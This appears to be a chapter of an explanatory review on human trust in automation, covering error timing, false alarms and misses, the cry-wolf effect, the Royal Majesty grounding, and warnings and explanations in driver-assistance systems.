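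The early swerves may also have come too late to shape a first impression, because the drivers had already completed a familiarisation drive and two full drives. The first full drive was sunny, with highly reliable automation. In the second, the researchers increased the risk with heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. They also told drivers that half of their payment depended on how well this drive went, although everyone was due the full amount.

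Drivers' trust averaged 3.77 out of 7 in the second drive, compared with 5.72 in the sunny drive. They took control an average of 3.3 times instead of 1.3, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video instead of 42%. Everyone completed the two drives in the same order, but the researchers argue that this should have made the drop in trust smaller, since trust usually grows with use. A bigger problem is that the slight swerves were themselves signs of poor automation, so the experiment cannot separate drivers' response to risk from their response to what the car did.

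Every driver had seen the car drift four times before its "early" failure in the third drive. The researchers told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, but they may still have carried over some of what they had learned. A fairer test of first impressions would put the failure in the first few minutes of a driver's first drive in the car.

In the experiment, the early group's trust fell after the first swerve. But 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, trust was significantly higher than at the previous rating, and it kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. Surprisingly, the second failure did not lower trust again, perhaps because drivers had learned from the first that the car would return to its lane, or at least that they could handle a swerve.

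Ebinger and colleagues describe the recovery as complete, but everyone in the third drive experienced a failure, so the final ratings cannot show how much drivers would have trusted a car that had never swerved. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, trust also climbed after an early failure, but it stayed below that of people who had not seen one. Ebinger and colleagues' late group also had only about three minutes left after its second swerve, too little to show whether trust recovers equally well from late failures.

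Drivers watched the road more during the failure and less after it, without such a lag. But the researchers averaged where drivers looked over one-minute periods, and each swerve lasted only about 20 seconds, so they could easily have missed a half-minute delay between the end of a swerve and a driver's return to the video.

### Early errors in AI advice

Early errors seem to reduce people's reliance on advice more than late errors do. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people assessed 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, but soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it later recovered too. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people tolerate an occasional error more readily once they have had time to build trust in a system.

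This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because one group's fall could be significant and the other's not even if the two falls were similar in size. But other research also suggests that timing matters. In two experiments, *When Algorithms Err* found that a substantial early error caused a large and lasting fall in reliance on an algorithm, while a late one caused a smaller, temporary fall.

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) also reports that the timing of errors no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. Perhaps people who can use part of a prediction do not feel they have to either follow the algorithm or abandon it. Someone who loses some confidence in a sales forecast, for example, could move their own estimate only halfway towards it.

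Final trust ratings often show a recency effect, but early errors have more influence on reliance. People make a fresh judgement when they give a final rating, and the latest error is easy to remember. When they use advice case after case, they may decide early how much attention to give it and then keep to that habit.

*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis that covers several experiments and interviews with logistics professionals, supports this idea. It concludes that initial experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so that they rely on an AI system too much or too little for a time. It also finds that people tolerate errors more as they get to know a system, and warns that this tolerance isn't always appropriate.

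An early error can be useful if it stops people from relying on a system too much. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen an early failure trusted the automated aid less but used it more safely.

### When reliability changes gradually

A system can also improve or get worse over a long period. The operator then has to notice that errors have become more or less common, which takes time even for someone who counts every error correctly.

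Suppose a system's reliability falls from 100% to 90%. The operator has no sign of the change until the first error, and there is a 35% chance that the next ten trials will contain no errors. If reliability keeps falling by ten percentage points every 50 trials, it will be 50% during the sixth set of 50. An operator who averages all the outcomes since the start will finish that set with a trust of 75, 25 points too high. If reliability instead rose from 50% to 100% in the same steps, this operator would also finish at 75, 25 points too low.

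An operator who counts only the last 20 trials will catch up with each change in reliability within 20 trials. But luck strongly affects such a small sample. When a system is 80% reliable, the share of successes in 20 trials has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so this operator's trust would often rise or fall by several points even when the system had not changed. An operator who adjusts faster to real changes in reliability will also react more to chance runs of successes and failures.

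In Sanchez's farm-vehicle simulator, older adults took longer than younger adults to adjust their behaviour to the characteristics of the automation.

In their colour-judging experiment, Rittenberg and colleagues used the same steps of ten percentage points every 50 trials and asked participants to rate their trust every 10 trials. Trust declined even in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. In the group whose aid got worse, trust rose slightly at first, while the aid was still perfect, then fell after a delay.

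They then ran a second experiment in which the aid started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth set of trials and stayed there. This time, trust rose over the first four sets and then levelled off. Trust seems able to follow an improvement if the system is reasonably good to begin with. However, the researchers recruited this group of 49 people separately, and during the first set its members trusted their 70% reliable aid less than the earlier group had trusted its 50% reliable one. A better first impression therefore can't explain why their trust rose later.

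Participants may also have found it hard to notice the improvement. They never learned whether their own answers or the aid's recommendations were correct, and the pictures were hard to judge, with 51% of the squares in one colour and 49% in the other. The aid's reliability affected trust more among people who were more confident in their own ability. If that confidence was justified, they may have been better at telling when the aid was wrong.

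Participants' answers became more accurate as the aid that started at 50% improved, which suggests that they were still following at least some of its advice while their trust in it declined.

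## How do false alarms and missed events affect trust?

False alarms mostly make operators slower or less likely to act on a warning. Missed events mostly make them check more while the system is silent. Experiments have had mixed results on whether false alarms also increase this checking. The effect on trust depends partly on whether operators can see what set off the alarm.

### Trading false alarms against misses

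A smoke detector measures particles in the air and sounds when the reading passes a threshold. Burnt toast can give a higher reading than a small fire, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more fires but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both missed fires and false alarms takes a better sensor.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose a certain reading means that the probability of a fire is p. A false alarm costs C_FA, a miss costs C_miss, and correct warnings and correct silence cost nothing. The expected cost of sounding the alarm is then (1 − p) × C_FA, and the expected cost of staying silent is p × C_miss. Sounding the alarm is cheaper when

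p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector should sound whenever the probability of a fire is above 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. In borderline cases, a designer who follows this rule accepts 99 false alarms for every real fire.

### How a good detector can be wrong 98% of the time

Most warnings about a rare event can be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose an event is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a detector gives a warning in 95% of checks when the event is present and in 5% when it is absent. In 100,000 checks, there will be 100 events, and the detector will catch 95 of them. It will also give false alarms in 5% of the other 99,900 checks, or 4,995 times. Only 95 of its 5,090 warnings, about 2%, will be right.

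But when the detector stays silent, it is right 94,905 times out of 94,910. An operator who understood this detector would doubt its warnings and trust its silence almost completely. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that operators can learn from experience how often a detector's warnings and silences are right, but not its hit rate or false alarm rate.

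Overall reliability is a poor guide here. This detector is correct in 95% of checks, well above the roughly 70% at which trust tended to rise in earlier experiments, but a broken detector that never sounded would be correct in 99.9%.

The table shows how the same detector performs when its designer moves the threshold. Readings are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width with and without an event. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 99.

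| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Misses in 100,000 checks | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17% | 1 | 16,750 | 0.6% | 16,849 |
| 95% | 5% | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 5,490 |
| 83% | 1% | 17 | 999 | 7.7% | 2,682 |
| 58% | 0.1% | 42 | 100 | 37% | 4,258 |

The lowest-cost setting in the table is very close to the one the cost rule gives. It detects 83% of events, but about 12 of every 13 warnings are false.

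The rule also doesn't account for how the operator will react to the next warning. If false alarms make people less likely to act on real warnings, each one does more harm than the interruption it causes. Suppose the full harm of a false alarm is 11 instead of 1. The detector should then warn only when the probability of an event is above 10%, and the setting with a 58% hit rate has the lowest total harm in the table, at 5,258 compared with 12,672 for the setting that was best before. So designers need to know how much false alarms reduce people's responses to later warnings. Graded warnings, which the next section covers, don't require a single threshold.

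### Compliance and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance means doing what a warning directs. Reliance on silence, which alarm researchers usually just call "reliance", means not checking for problems while the alarm is silent. A driver complies by braking at a collision warning, and relies on silence by looking at a phone because the car has given no warning.

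In Meyer's account, false alarms should affect only compliance, and misses should affect only reliance on silence. This would be rational, because if a detector never misses anything, an operator has no reason to check during silence, however many false alarms the detector gives.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place and pressed a key whenever a gauge left its safe range. The gauge was hard to read, and the safe range changed every 30 seconds. One group monitored the gauge without help. The other three had an automated aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. The aid was either perfect or 60% reliable, and students with an unreliable aid knew which kind of error it would make.

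Each student completed 80 trials, half of them with a failure. The table compares the three aids.

| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms in 40 trials without a failure | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Time to respond to a correct alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Correct silence that students accepted | 93% | 92% | 82% |

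Misses affected only how much students relied on the aid's silence, as Meyer's account predicts. Students whose aid missed failures checked the gauge often enough to catch 95% of them, but when the aid signaled a failure, they responded as fast as students with a perfect aid. False alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took longer to respond to a real failure than students with no aid, who needed 0.91 seconds on the same trials.

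Dixon and colleagues measured tracking errors on the joystick task in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure had no need to watch the gauge then. Surprisingly, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and roughly 100 to 130 for those with a perfect aid or no aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence.

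They offer several possible reasons. The frequent alarms may have kept drawing attention to the gauge. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, which people may discover late or never, so people may conclude that the system is bad in general. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm.

This last explanation seems stronger than Dixon and colleagues allow. The aid with false alarms gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, so it made sense for students to prepare for one. They may not have doubted the aid's silence, since they accepted it on trials without a failure about as often as students with a perfect aid did. Dixon and colleagues object that early glances should have made responses faster, whereas responses were slower. But the students may have looked early and still checked the gauge again after the alarm.

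*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) found the separate effects that Meyer's account predicts. Its 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a second system that signalled problems. Each participant used this second system at both 90% and 60% reliability. Its errors were mainly false alarms for half of the participants and mainly misses for the other half. False alarms affected compliance but not reliance on silence, and misses affected reliance on silence but not compliance.

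The lower reliability was the same as in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, so reliability alone can't explain the disagreement. Earlier studies are also divided. Manzey and colleagues cite several that support separate effects and several in which false alarms affected both responses, including *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, which Meyer co-wrote. It is well established that false alarms reduce compliance. Whether they also affect how much operators rely on silence may depend on how often alarms interrupt their other work.

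### Does trust explain these responses?

Chancey and Handley tested whether false alarms and misses change operators' behaviour by changing their trust. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Trust helped to explain why false alarms reduced compliance. But the evidence favoured the view that trust played no part in why misses led operators to rely less on the system's silence and check more.

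Chancey (2016) had predicted this difference in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation on the same experiment. Chancey argues that trust affects behaviour only when operators face an obvious choice about whether to depend on the system and know that something is at risk. An alarm presents such a choice. Operators usually don't face one when the system is silent, so they may just get into the habit of looking at the gauge more often.

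In a high-risk version of the task, false alarms affected compliance through participants' beliefs about the system's purpose, and indirectly affected reliance on its silence through beliefs about how the system worked. Neither effect appeared in the low-risk version. So even this experiment leaves open the possibility that false alarms make people check more when the system is silent.

Trust may not always explain compliance. In an experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, how often people responded to alarms depended on how reliable they thought the alarms were, but the researchers could not show that trust linked the two. People may act on their estimate of how likely an alarm is to be correct without much change in how they feel about the system, just as someone can bet against a football team they like.

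### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

After many false alarms, people respond to new alarms slowly or ignore them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and Breznitz wrote an early account of it in 1984. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Getty and colleagues in which most people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm Responses* (1993), James Bliss gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on another task. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton call this probability matching in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm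 and the difficulty of the other task also had modest effects on responses.

Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. An operator who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625).

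The same weighing of consequences that determines the threshold also determines whether an operator should answer all alarms or none. If missing an event is 99 times as bad as responding needlessly, the operator should answer every alarm even when only 2% are true. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be rational, but it becomes dangerous when misses have very serious consequences.

Average response rates can also make people seem to match how often they respond to how often the alarm is right, even when they don't. In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students checked the quality of containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. A red light signalled that a container should be reworked. Depending on the group, the light was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Students knew how often it was right but could not check individual containers.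 They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the best strategy was to obey every red light if more than half were right, and none if fewer than half were.

In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were correct, the average response rates looked almost exactly like probability matching. But of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 3 answered nearly all of them, and only 16 mixed their responses. In the two groups with more reliable alarms, 16 of 21 students answered nearly every alarm. Most students therefore used an all-or-none strategy, unlike the participants in Bliss's experiment. Those who mixed their responses usually answered more alarms than matching would predict. For example, they answered 66% in the group where 50% of the alarms were correct.

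Students were less careful when there was no alarm. In the group with the most reliable alarms, bad containers were so common that the green light, which meant no alarm, was right only 41% of the time. The best strategy was to ignore the green light and rework every container, but only two students consistently did so.

In three further experiments, students could check each container before deciding. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when it took more effort. Extra work on other tasks also affected how students responded. Operators often ignore alarms because they can't quickly tell which ones are true, so giving them a quick way to check may be more practical than removing every false alarm.

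Experience with the job may matter too. In Sanchez's farm-vehicle simulator, people who had operated agricultural vehicles were less likely to rely on the collision alarms than people who had not. The experienced operators may have had more confidence in their own view of what was ahead.

Frequent warnings might also make people react more slowly, even when the warnings are true. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, by Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, reanalysed data from Desai and colleagues' 2012 robot experiment, in which a voice announced each wrong turn the robot made. Among people who changed the robot's mode after a warning, those who had let more warnings pass took longer to react to the latest one (a correlation of 0.475) and trusted the robot less (−0.40). But these are only correlations from a small number of mode changes, and people who react slowly will let more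 warnings pass anyway.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers use a system that alerts them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. A high rate of false alerts could have terrible consequences. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) notes that, according to some accounts, aircraft collisions have been partly due to the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to alarms after many false ones.

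Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in real work by examining radar records around 497 alerts at five control facilities. The records showed whether an aircraft changed course, how soon it did so, and whether aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. Of the alerts, 47% were false. But at facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not ignore more alerts or respond more slowly to true ones, and no more aircraft came too close together. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

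This evidence is valuable because it comes from professionals doing their normal work. It also fits the later laboratory finding that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them, since controllers can check an alert against the radar screen. And a controller who has already spotted a conflict doesn't need to trust the alert. However, a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect, and facilities differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts.

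*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* covered several types of alert and found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts. That alone doesn't demonstrate a cry-wolf effect, because many of the alerts were very brief and a controller may rightly decide that no action is needed.

False alerts can also be much more common than 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a control system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, leaving only 0.6% true, the same share as for the most sensitive setting in the earlier table. The absence of a cry-wolf effect when about half of alerts are true is weak evidence that a system like this would not cause one.

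### Unnecessary alarms that make sense

Some false alerts have a cause that is obvious to controllers. For example, an alert may continue after the controller has dealt with a conflict, because the system has not detected the solution. The controller can understand why the alert continues, even though it is no help.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested whether the difference between unnecessary alarms and false alarms matters to drivers. They define an unnecessary alarm as one that the designers intended and whose cause the driver can see, but which the driver doesn't need, such as an alarm that sounds when the vehicle ahead slows gently to turn right. They define a false alarm as one that seems random to the driver, such as an alarm caused by sensor noise. Ordinary counts of hits and false alarms treat the two as the same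 error.

Sixty-four participants drove for about 27 minutes in a simulator. They encountered 12 harmless events, such as a parked car adjusting its position, and 5 that required them to brake or steer to avoid a crash. One group had no warning system, and the other three were warned of all 5 dangerous events. The second group received no other alarms. The third also received 12 unnecessary alarms, each timed to a harmless event, and the fourth also received 12 false alarms about 100 metres before or after the harmless events. In both the third and fourth groups, 5 of the 17 alarms (29%) were correct.

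Drivers who had received false alarms rated their trust at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for those who had received unnecessary alarms and 3.3 for those whose system gave only accurate ones. Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms but only 35% of the false ones. Each unnecessary alarm came with a vehicle that drivers might have slowed down for anyway, which may explain part of the difference. But drivers who received these alarms braked more often than drivers who met the same vehicles without an alarm.

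Unnecessary alarms and false alarms had different effects on how drivers handled real danger. In the four dangerous events that developed gradually, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had received false alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. The groups did not clearly differ in the last event, in which a parked car suddenly pulled out.

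Lees and Lee suggest that unnecessary alarms help drivers learn how a system works. Drivers can see from the vehicle that set off the alarm what the sensors can detect, so they have reason to expect a warning when a similar vehicle becomes dangerous. Another explanation is that an unnecessary alarm still draws drivers' attention to a real vehicle, whereas a false alarm doesn't. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every alarm with a visible cause also drew attention to a real vehicle.

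When drivers were also searching through a list on a touchscreen, all three warning systems, even the one with false alarms, helped them take their foot off the accelerator sooner in the gradual emergencies.

Alarms were also far more frequent than in normal driving. At the simulated 35 miles per hour, 12 false alarms in 27 minutes is about 76 per 100 miles, while a field test that Lees and Lee cite recorded 0.45. A few unexplained alarms a month might do less harm than 12 in half an hour. Unnecessary alarms might also become irritating over several months, even if drivers know what causes them.

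### Drivers who switch assistance off

Drivers who dislike a system's alarms can switch it off, but they then lose the useful alarms too. The Polish news site Interia describes a survey of 2,000 drivers of new cars by the Australian insurer IAG in *To najbardziej wkurza kierowców w nowych autach*. Six in ten said they switched off driver assistance features, which include automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping and collision warnings. 38% called the systems distracting, and 34% said they could make it harder to drive safely.

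These figures don't show how many drivers leave every system off, since someone who turns off a speed warning on one road may keep emergency braking on all the time. The survey also doesn't establish that false alarms were why drivers turned systems off. Many drivers had learned by trial and error what their car's systems do, and 69% of those who had recently taken lessons or a driving test said that nobody had taught them to use the systems. Some alarms that engineers would call unnecessary may therefore seem random to the driver.

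*Allt fler missbrukar bilens säkerhetssystem*, an article by the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports that a Tesla Model Y tested by the British organisation Thatcham Research sometimes braked hard for hazards that it had misread or that did not exist. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, worried that drivers would become annoyed and turn the system off. He said a car that intervenes more readily than the rules require may therefore protect its driver less.

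Other drivers depend on assistance too much. Dagens PS also describes a survey of 2,032 people by the insurer AXA, in which 44% said they paid less attention because they relied on these systems. Making a system less sensitive might keep more drivers from switching it off, but it would also miss more events, including for drivers who are paying less attention.

Interia reports that ANCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Australia, announced that from 2026 it would take points off models whose driver-assistance systems react too aggressively or too readily. In the new tests, ANCAP also drives cars in real traffic to assess how accurately they recognise road signs and how abruptly their lane-keeping intervenes. The deductions give manufacturers a reason to reduce needless interventions, whereas a test that only counts detected hazards encourages them to make their systems more sensitive.

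The result of such a test can depend heavily on how testers count errors. Thatcham found that an MG ZS displayed the correct speed limit for 91.3% of a long drive, but at 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. Under the first measure, a car that reads one sign correctly on a long road gets credit for every kilometre until the next sign, but its driver is most likely to notice whether the display is right when the limit changes.

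## Does it matter when and how the operator is told of an error?

Drivers seem to lose less trust when a car announces a failure than when it fails in the same way silently, and they may lose hardly any if they knew about the weakness beforehand. Explanations and apologies can also protect trust, even when the system has not improved. But operators may not notice a silent failure, and so may not lose any trust.

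### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The next evening it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a loose cable led to the accident.

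The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. This estimate left out the wind and current, which pushed the ship west-southwest. Over the next 33 and a half hours, the ship drifted off its route at an average of only half a nautical mile per hour.

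The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second, much like a wristwatch alarm. It also displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about 3 inches high for the rest of the voyage. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch, and they could not easily see or hear it. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to check for this. The officers knew what the letters meant, but they apparently copied positions from the same screen every hour without noticing them.

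The officers were used to a much more obvious warning when the GPS signal failed. On earlier voyages, brief failures had usually set off an alarm and made the map on the radar screen jump about. The alarm sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated for itself. This time the alarm stayed silent and the map looked normal. The autopilot and the GPS receiver were both using dead reckoning with the same speed and heading instruments, so their positions matched even though both were wrong. If the alarm had compared the GPS position with the ship's true position, it would have sounded after about 13 minutes at the average rate of drift.

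Other checks also failed to reveal the error. The hourly positions on the chart came from the GPS receiver, so they could not show that it was wrong. On the second evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. It was probably another buoy about 15 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had. He later testified that the GPS showed the ship on its route and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

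Lookouts then reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line points out that a chart would have shown him there should be no shallow water in the shipping lane. The ship also had a second receiver, which used radio stations on land and gave the correct position after the grounding. The second officer regarded it as a backup for the GPS, so he had no reason to look at it until he knew the GPS had failed.

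Nobody asked the officers to rate their trust during the voyage, so the evidence for it comes from what they did and what they said afterwards. The NTSB suggests that after the GPS had worked reliably for three and a half years, the officers may have thought they didn't need a second source of position.

### What operators can learn from a warning

An operator may hear about a failure before it happens, while it is happening, afterwards, or never. The table shows what they can learn in each case.

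| When the operator is told | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Before the failure | The system has a limit here and can recognise it in time |
| During the failure | The system has failed and can detect this kind of failure, but perhaps cannot foresee it |
| Afterwards, with an explanation | Why the system failed and when it might fail again, if the explanation is correct |
| Never | Nothing, unless they notice the failure themselves |

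An operator who notices a silent failure has reason to lose trust both because the system failed and because it did not report the failure. Suppose a driver has had no warnings in 50 trips and assumed that there were no faults. If they then notice the car drifting out of its lane without a warning, they can no longer be sure about the earlier trips, since they may have missed other faults while looking at their phone.

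Operators can also draw the wrong lesson from warnings. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had concluded from earlier alarms that any GPS failure would be obvious, which was true only of the kind of failure they had experienced.

People can take a long time to notice a silent failure even when they are watching the machine. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) examines how people react when a robot leads them badly through a virtual building. In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another robot got stuck against a wall, and people did not understand that it had failed. The researchers had to drop both robots from the experiment because participants could not lose trust over a failure they had not recognised.

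### Announced and silent failures in cars

Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, compared the same failure with and without a warning. They analysed data from 50 people who each took four short trips in a driving simulator. On every trip, the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. On two trips, a message to brake appeared when a collision was less than five seconds away, and on the other two there was no message.

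After each trip, drivers rated how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

The warning raised the score by about 1.1 points in light traffic and 0.5 in heavy traffic. Some of this increase may reflect understanding more than trust, because a driver who has read a message about braking knows more about what is happening. All the drivers had also practised responding to a warning during training, so they had reason to expect one. The lack of a warning might damage trust less in a car that had never given any.

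Drivers' general trust in automated cars fell during the session. Beforehand, 74% agreed that they would feel safe in one, compared with 28% afterwards. Since every driver experienced both announced and silent failures, the study cannot show how much each type contributed to the fall.

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany studied two kinds of announced failure in a driving simulator. In their first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while an automated car drove them along a motorway, and regularly rated their trust from 1 to 7. When the car reached a limit of its abilities, it issued a takeover request, and the driver briefly took control. Average trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28, then returned to 5.52 at the next rating.

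Later, about half of the drivers experienced a fault in the car. The car gave no advance warning, but it signalled the fault when it happened, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. These drivers' trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 and then recovered to 5.74. By the end of the main drive, they trusted the car about as much as drivers who had not experienced a fault.

The fault therefore lowered trust more than twice as much as the takeover request. The lack of advance warning may be one reason, but stopping at the roadside is also a bigger interruption than steering for a while. Everyone also experienced the takeover request first, when they knew the car less well.

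Near the end of the session, all the drivers received a second takeover request. This time their trust fell and was still low at the final rating, whether or not they had experienced the fault. There was only one rating after that phase of manual driving, so their trust may have needed longer to recover. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that frequent takeover requests are harmless.

Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, found little sign that repeated requests to take over harmed drivers' trust. Their 20 drivers used two versions of an automated car for about half an hour each. One version handled most difficulties itself, such as roadworks and missing lane markings, while the other always requested that the driver take over. Drivers rated their comfort 18 times, as a stand-in for trust. The order in which they used the two versions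 had no significant effect on how their comfort developed, and most drivers became more comfortable or stayed about the same. Both versions always issued a request when they needed help. With only 20 drivers, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Comfort is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a driver can feel comfortable in a car while expecting to take over often.

### Telling drivers before they start

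In their second experiment, the Ulm researchers tested whether telling drivers about a weakness beforehand would protect their trust. They told some of the 47 participants that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. These drivers also learned how the car would stop and experienced such a stop once in practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

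The table shows average trust around the fault, including the group from the first experiment.

| What drivers knew about the fault | Before | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it in practice, but did not know why it happened (first experiment) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Knew only that a safe mode existed (second experiment) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Had experienced it and knew why it happened (second experiment) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

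Trust hardly changed among the drivers who knew the reason. Practice alone probably does not explain this, because drivers in the first experiment had also practised and their trust still fell by 0.63 points. However, the two groups in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people. Trust dipped significantly in one group and showed no significant dip in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them.

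It is reasonable for trust to stay steady when a car fails exactly as the driver expected, because the failure tells them nothing new. But a driver who expects the failure should trust the car less from the start. Before the main drive, informed drivers' trust averaged 5.19, not significantly different from the others' 5.33. Perhaps all the drivers already assumed the car would have weaknesses of this sort. Or the explanation may have made the weakness sound like something the designers had under control, in which case it may have protected unwarranted trust.

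General information about a system also matters. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) found that information about an automated car's trustworthiness affected drivers' trust when they later used the car.

### Early and late warnings

A warning can also come too late to be useful. In *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2006) varied when a collision alarm sounded in a driving simulator, at several speeds and distances from the car ahead. Drivers' trust depended more on how promptly the alarm sounded than on how much it improved their braking. Drivers regarded an alarm as late if they had already started to brake when it sounded, and their trust then fell substantially.

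This resembles the contrast effect in Yang and colleagues' memory task, where people gave an aid more credit for being right when they had been wrong themselves. A driver who is already braking when the alarm sounds has reacted without its help. The alarm might have saved them if they had been looking elsewhere, but they can't judge it by a situation they haven't experienced.

Sounding every alarm earlier would avoid this problem, but it would also leave more time for the car ahead to speed up again or turn off the road, so drivers would more often see no reason for the alarm. As the previous section explained, alarms without a visible cause are especially damaging to trust.

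The timing of warnings also varies, because the car has to predict what other vehicles will do. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, tested the effect of this variation on 36 people driving through a simulated roundabout. Half of them received warnings close to the intended time, and the other half received warnings with larger timing errors. Trust rose over time in the first group and fell in the second. Among the warnings with large errors, those further from the intended time did more harm to both trust and safe driving.

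The spread of timing errors matters even if warnings come at the right time on average. Suppose a car should warn its driver 3 seconds before a collision, and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to avoid it. If the timing follows a bell curve around that 3-second target, about 2% of warnings come too late with a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds, and 31% with a standard deviation of 1 second. With the larger spread, some warnings also come a second or two early, when the driver may not yet be able to see any danger.

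Drivers are probably right to trust a system less when its timing is so erratic. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore encouraging, since it suggests that drivers can tell good timing from bad within a single session.

### Explanations of errors

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students first assumed the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this trust was unwarranted.

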